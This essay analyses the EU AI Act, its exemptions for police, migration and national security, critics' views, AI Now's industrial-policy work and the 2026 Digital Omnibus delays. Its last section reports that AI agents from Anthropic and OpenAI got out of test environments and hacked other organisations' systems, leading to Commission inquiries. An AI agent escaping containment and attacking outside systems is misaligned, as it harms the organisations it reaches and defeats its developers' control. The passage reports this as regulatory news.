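The Act partly met the campaigners' demands on policing. They wanted a ban on both live and recorded facial recognition in public spaces. The Act lets police use live recognition to search for victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find people suspected of certain serious crimes, with permission from a court or independent authority. The Parliament had tried to remove such exceptions, but the negotiators restored them. Smuha and Yeung fear that cities will install the cameras for rare cases and then use them more widely. The Act does not ban recognition on recorded footage. It bans only certain forms of crime prediction, and it bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so police can still use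 emotion recognition. Kaltheuner had co-written a call for the United States to ban police facial recognition, but has made no known statement on this compromise.

Lawmakers refused most of the coalition's demands on migration. The coalition found that none of the Act's bans meaningfully applies at borders. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a closed part of the database, with less information, and AI in the EU's large migration databases does not have to comply until 2030.

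The Act does not apply to systems used solely for national security, whether a government or a company runs them. The coalition had unsuccessfully asked for exemptions to be justified case by case, since a government could otherwise cite national security to introduce mass biometric surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards.

### Disagreement over what the Act achieved

Smuha and Yeung object more to who applies the rules than to particular exemptions. Providers judge whether the remaining risk to people's rights is "acceptable", and the people who bear that risk might disagree. Engineers make up most of the private bodies that write the technical standards, and Smuha and Yeung doubt that a test method can measure an interference with a right.

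Their evidence from other products is mixed. They cite a comparison in which toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where makers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires outside testing. The difference could reflect more dangerous toys or more vigilant authorities. They also cite the French company PIP, which sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to about 40,000 women in France. An outside body had certified the implants after auditing the company's quality system, but was not required to inspect the implants themselves. The scandal shows that checking paperwork can fail badly, and that having an independent auditor do it would not help.

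Pavlidis argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds in the Act. Some uses are banned because they violate rights, a system's risk to rights helps decide whether it is high-risk, and an authority can order a physically harmless product off the market because it endangers rights. Bodies that protect rights, such as equality bodies, can demand a system's documentation and ask for technical tests. This is a real change from ordinary product law. Gauci replies that those bodies can't stop a system themselves, and that no individual right can defeat a product that passes its technical audit. Pavlidis partly concedes this, accepting that legal complexity and lack of information make AI decisions hard to challenge in practice. The thresholds are less useful to a rejected applicant if only the provider and the regulator can invoke them.

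Not all civil liberties groups object to the risk tiers themselves. *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, from the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, finds it sensible from a human rights perspective for rules to tighten as risks to people's rights grow, but objects that lawmakers did not consistently sort systems by those risks. The Act's treatment of emotion recognition supports this objection, because it protects workers but not asylum seekers, who have far more to lose.

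Uuk defends the Act on different grounds. Critics say ChatGPT showed that the Act was obsolete, and Uuk answers that lawmakers noticed the gap, rewrote the law during the negotiations and set up an office to keep the rules current. Uuk helped shape these provisions and so is hardly a neutral judge, but the dates support the account. Uuk leaves the question of whether the rules work to enforcement, and also says little about redress. Lawmakers added duties for developers when they adapted the Act to general-purpose models, while the remedies for affected people came from a separate push by the Parliament.

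## After adoption, 2024 to 2026: market power and the revision of the Act

In October 2024, two months after the Act entered into force, the AI Now Institute published *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, a collection of essays and interviews on how Europe should spend public money on AI. Kaltheuner wrote the opening chapter with Leevi Saari, who researches EU policy for the institute, and the institute's two directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West. The chapter is mostly about industrial policy, meaning the subsidies, investments and purchases governments use to try to build up an industry. It also contains the only known criticism of the Act's risk-based design that carries Kaltheuner's name.

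The four authors call the Act's "risk-based product safety approach" "not sufficient and sometimes even counterproductive" for protecting people from rights violations in many sensitive contexts. They observe that opponents of regulation keep citing the Act as excessively burdensome, although it has many exemptions for police, migration control and security agencies, whose use of AI can harm people most directly.

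They say little more about the Act. In support, they cite two statements by civil society groups, including the coalition's spring 2024 assessment of the final text, but they don't explain how the approach could be counterproductive. Perhaps they had in mind an agency that answers a claimant's complaint by pointing to the supplier's declaration of conformity, using a check meant to protect the claimant to defend itself. The chapter shows that Kaltheuner shares the rights groups' objection but adds no new argument for it.

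The passage on enforcement has more substance. The authors reject the choice between regulation and innovation because every market has rules. Europe already had data protection and competition laws, and they argue that weak enforcement let surveillance-based business models spread and kept alternatives from emerging. On this view, when an authority fails to enforce someone's GDPR rights, that person loses privacy and the offending company gains an advantage over more careful competitors. This is the chapter's best link between rights and market power, but it explains the position of companies that grew by collecting personal data much better than it explains Nvidia's position in chips or Amazon's in cloud computing.

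The chapter also returns to welfare, warning against pushing AI into public services wholesale and citing Human Rights Watch among those who have documented discrimination and exclusion. It calls on governments to ask what role, if any, AI should play in these services, rather than merely weigh risks against benefits. Access Now had also put the question of AI's role first, before the Commission published its draft. In an unsigned text announcing its work on industrial policy, AI Now asked what "public interest" means when the Act "failed to protect the rights of migrants", though nothing ties that sentence to Kaltheuner personally.

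### Public money and dominant firms

A month before the collection appeared, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, proposed raising public and private investment in the EU by €800 billion a year. Kaltheuner and her co-authors feared that much of the public money for AI would end up with the American companies that already lead the market.

An AI company needs computing power, data, capital, skilled staff and a way to reach customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are strong in all of these. A subsidised European start-up typically rents computing power and often builds its product on another company's model, so part of the subsidy goes to its suppliers. The paper reports some variety among the smaller European computing providers, but most of their machines run on Nvidia chips, and start-ups that want customers worldwide tend to use the three big clouds. Mistral,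 the French model developer, has a partnership with Microsoft for this reason.

The chapter calls for governments to attach conditions on accountability, climate and labour to any public funding, and to draft them with trade unions and affected communities. It cites the European Chips Act, a subsidy programme for semiconductor factories, as a warning. Another chapter of the collection reports that the programme imposed no social or environmental conditions and shut the public out of the negotiations.

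Such conditions could do some of what rights groups wanted from the AI Act. For instance, a government could require a welfare agency to publish the error rate of its fraud-scoring software before funding the software. But conditions bind only organisations that take the money, so an employer that buys a CV sorter with its own money would have no extra obligations to applicants.

### The 2026 series and the debate with Negele

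Kaltheuner continued this work in the *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, her newsletter with Saari for AI Now. Her name is on the issues from November 2024 to March 2025. The June 2025 issue, which lists only Saari and the institute, covered the campaign to "simplify" the AI Act and described a "playbook for hollowing out" the law.

In June 2026 Kaltheuner and Saari began a three-part series for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. They argue in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (2026) that EU policy wrongly assumes that whatever is good for European AI companies is good for Europe. Their main example in *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026) is Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build websites and apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends their requests to models from Anthropic and Google, so a good part of its revenue leaves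 Europe. In April, images posted online suggested that Anthropic had made a competing app builder.

Of the cases in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (2026), DeepL, a German translation company, is the closest to the rights argument. DeepL had made GDPR compliance and the use of its own servers a selling point. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it was partnering with Amazon's cloud business and would no longer process data only on those servers. Kaltheuner and Saari don't regard this as a betrayal, because they think no European provider could have offered the worldwide speed DeepL needed. Customers keep their GDPR rights, but a strict data protection law did not create a European cloud that could compete for DeepL's business.

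In a podcast debate against Maximilian Negele, transcribed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), Kaltheuner set out what she wants regulators to do. Negele is a researcher affiliated with the University of Oxford and co-author of *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe falls behind in AI and loses its economic and political independence. Days after the scenario was published in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models, a step that does not occur in the scenario until 2029.

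Negele and the scenario's co-authors want about 15% of the world's computing capacity to be in Europe by 2031. Kaltheuner said this would add as much electricity demand as all of Germany had in 2024. Her central recommendation, which she put before any investment, was that Europe should "much more actively shape this market". She questioned whether the same companies should be allowed to run the cloud, supply the models and sell the finished applications, and wanted customers to be able to switch easily between suppliers.

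She also said she leaned towards seeing AI as a "normal technology" that is useful for many tasks but not for everything, and that may spread more slowly than people expect. She warned that treating it as exceptional risks "surrendering" goals that Europeans have already agreed on democratically, such as protecting workers and the environment. She pointed out that the scenario recommends looser labour protections and treats public opposition as something to manage. She expected democratic institutions to suffer if governments forced through a huge data centre programme and it failed.

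Negele replied that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, when people also disliked the new railways and later took them for granted. European politicians, Negele argued, had done damage by promising to save the climate and the economy at once, and should explain the trade-offs to voters. Computing capacity in Europe would give it bargaining power if Washington cut off access again. Negele accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that AI's course isn't inevitable and that a few "tech oligarchs" could end up owning everything, and was open to shaping the market. But Negele's priority was general economic reform, such as more capital for growing companies and easier hiring of foreign engineers, with companies choosing where to compete.

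Kaltheuner's worry about concentration doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. If one company pulled permanently ahead, it would matter even more who controlled it. Her remedy is more vulnerable, because the freedom to switch suppliers helps only if a comparable model exists, and European competition law can't create one. Kaltheuner pointed out that Negele's bargaining chip has a weakness too, because American companies would own much of the new capacity. She compared the idea to Europe's old belief that trade with Russia would prevent conflict.

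The 2024 chapter extends the rights argument. It repeats the objection to the Act, adds weak enforcement as a cause of market power, and questions whether some public services should use AI at all. Of the 2026 texts, neither the first two parts of the series nor the debate deals with the AI Act, redress or the position of affected people. Kaltheuner retracts nothing in them, and since she advises AI Now on industrial policy and competition, the change may reflect her job more than her convictions. They are best read as a second line of work alongside the first. A competitive market would not replace rights in any case. If CAF, the French benefits agency, could choose among five suppliers of fraud scores instead of one, a wrongly flagged claimant would be no better off.

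### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The political mood in Brussels changed within a year of the Act's adoption. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, recall that in early 2024 the EU was still boasting of its regulatory power and preparing an AI Liability Directive to help assign blame and costs when AI systems harm people. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive. Losing it was worse for people seeking compensation than most of the changes that followed.

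Businesses complained that overlapping rules made it hard to compete with American and Asian rivals, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have started to apply.

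Those duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV sorters and benefit scores, sixteen months later than planned. They start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for high-risk AI built into products such as toys. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), stresses that the amendment leaves the Act's structure and risk-based approach in place.

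The amendment also loosens some duties permanently. For example, it leaves industrial machinery to existing product-safety law, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, and sets lighter requirements for smaller companies. The machinery exemption probably does little to weaken people's rights, since factory robots can injure workers but are rarely used to decide who gets a job or a benefit.

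The delay postpones the duties of providers and also those of deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment that campaigners had fought for. The public database of high-risk systems will also be late. Henning (2026) reports in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027.

The Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, points out that delaying the duties therefore exempts more systems, possibly for ever. The risk is greatest in the private sector, because systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age. CAF's score would eventually come under the rules, but an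 employer could go on using a CV sorter from 2027 that never has to meet them.

The amendment goes further than the original Act on one point. Glismann and Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, report a new ban on AI applications that can create sexualised deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, adds that the new restrictions also cover AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Rights groups had asked for this kind of outright ban from the start.

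EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) nevertheless urged lawmakers to reject the whole package. The digital rights network objected that the EU was postponing safeguards that had never applied, and wanted guidance, money and firm enforcement instead. Industry wanted the changes to go further. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European association, asked for a quick postponement followed by a separate and deeper reform.

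The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also thinks the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and that the EU has only gained time. Her criticism of the changes is largely right about stand-alone systems, because the provider of a CV sorter faces much the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. It is less fair to the machinery exemption, which is a real change for that industry. It is also hard to judge whether the duties are excessive before anyone has had to comply with them.

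The delay does illustrate a weakness in the Act's design. The Act protects people mostly through duties on companies, so lawmakers could suspend nearly all of that protection by moving a date. An applicant's right under the GDPR to ask for their data doesn't depend on that date. But lawmakers can weaken such rights too, and Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, describes the same deregulation drive as weakening the GDPR.

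### Enforcement against Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 despite the Omnibus. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

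Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face these powers. Both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026).

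Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption places such testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The dispute may therefore depend on whether the model was already on the market, and whether a test that accidentally reached real organisations counts as a test in real-world conditions.

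Kaltheuner and AI Now have made no known comment on the adopted Omnibus or on the planned investigations. Her work on Lovable suggests a practical problem with the Commission's toughest sanction, though she and Saari don't draw this conclusion. If the Commission took Anthropic's models off the European market, Lovable and other European companies that build on them would suddenly lose a supplier, much as they might if the US government cut them off. The Commission will probably prefer a fine, which would spare those companies. The more that European businesses depend on a provider, the harder it becomes to use the toughest sanction against it, so Kaltheuner's argument about market power does bear on whether regulators can enforce the Act.
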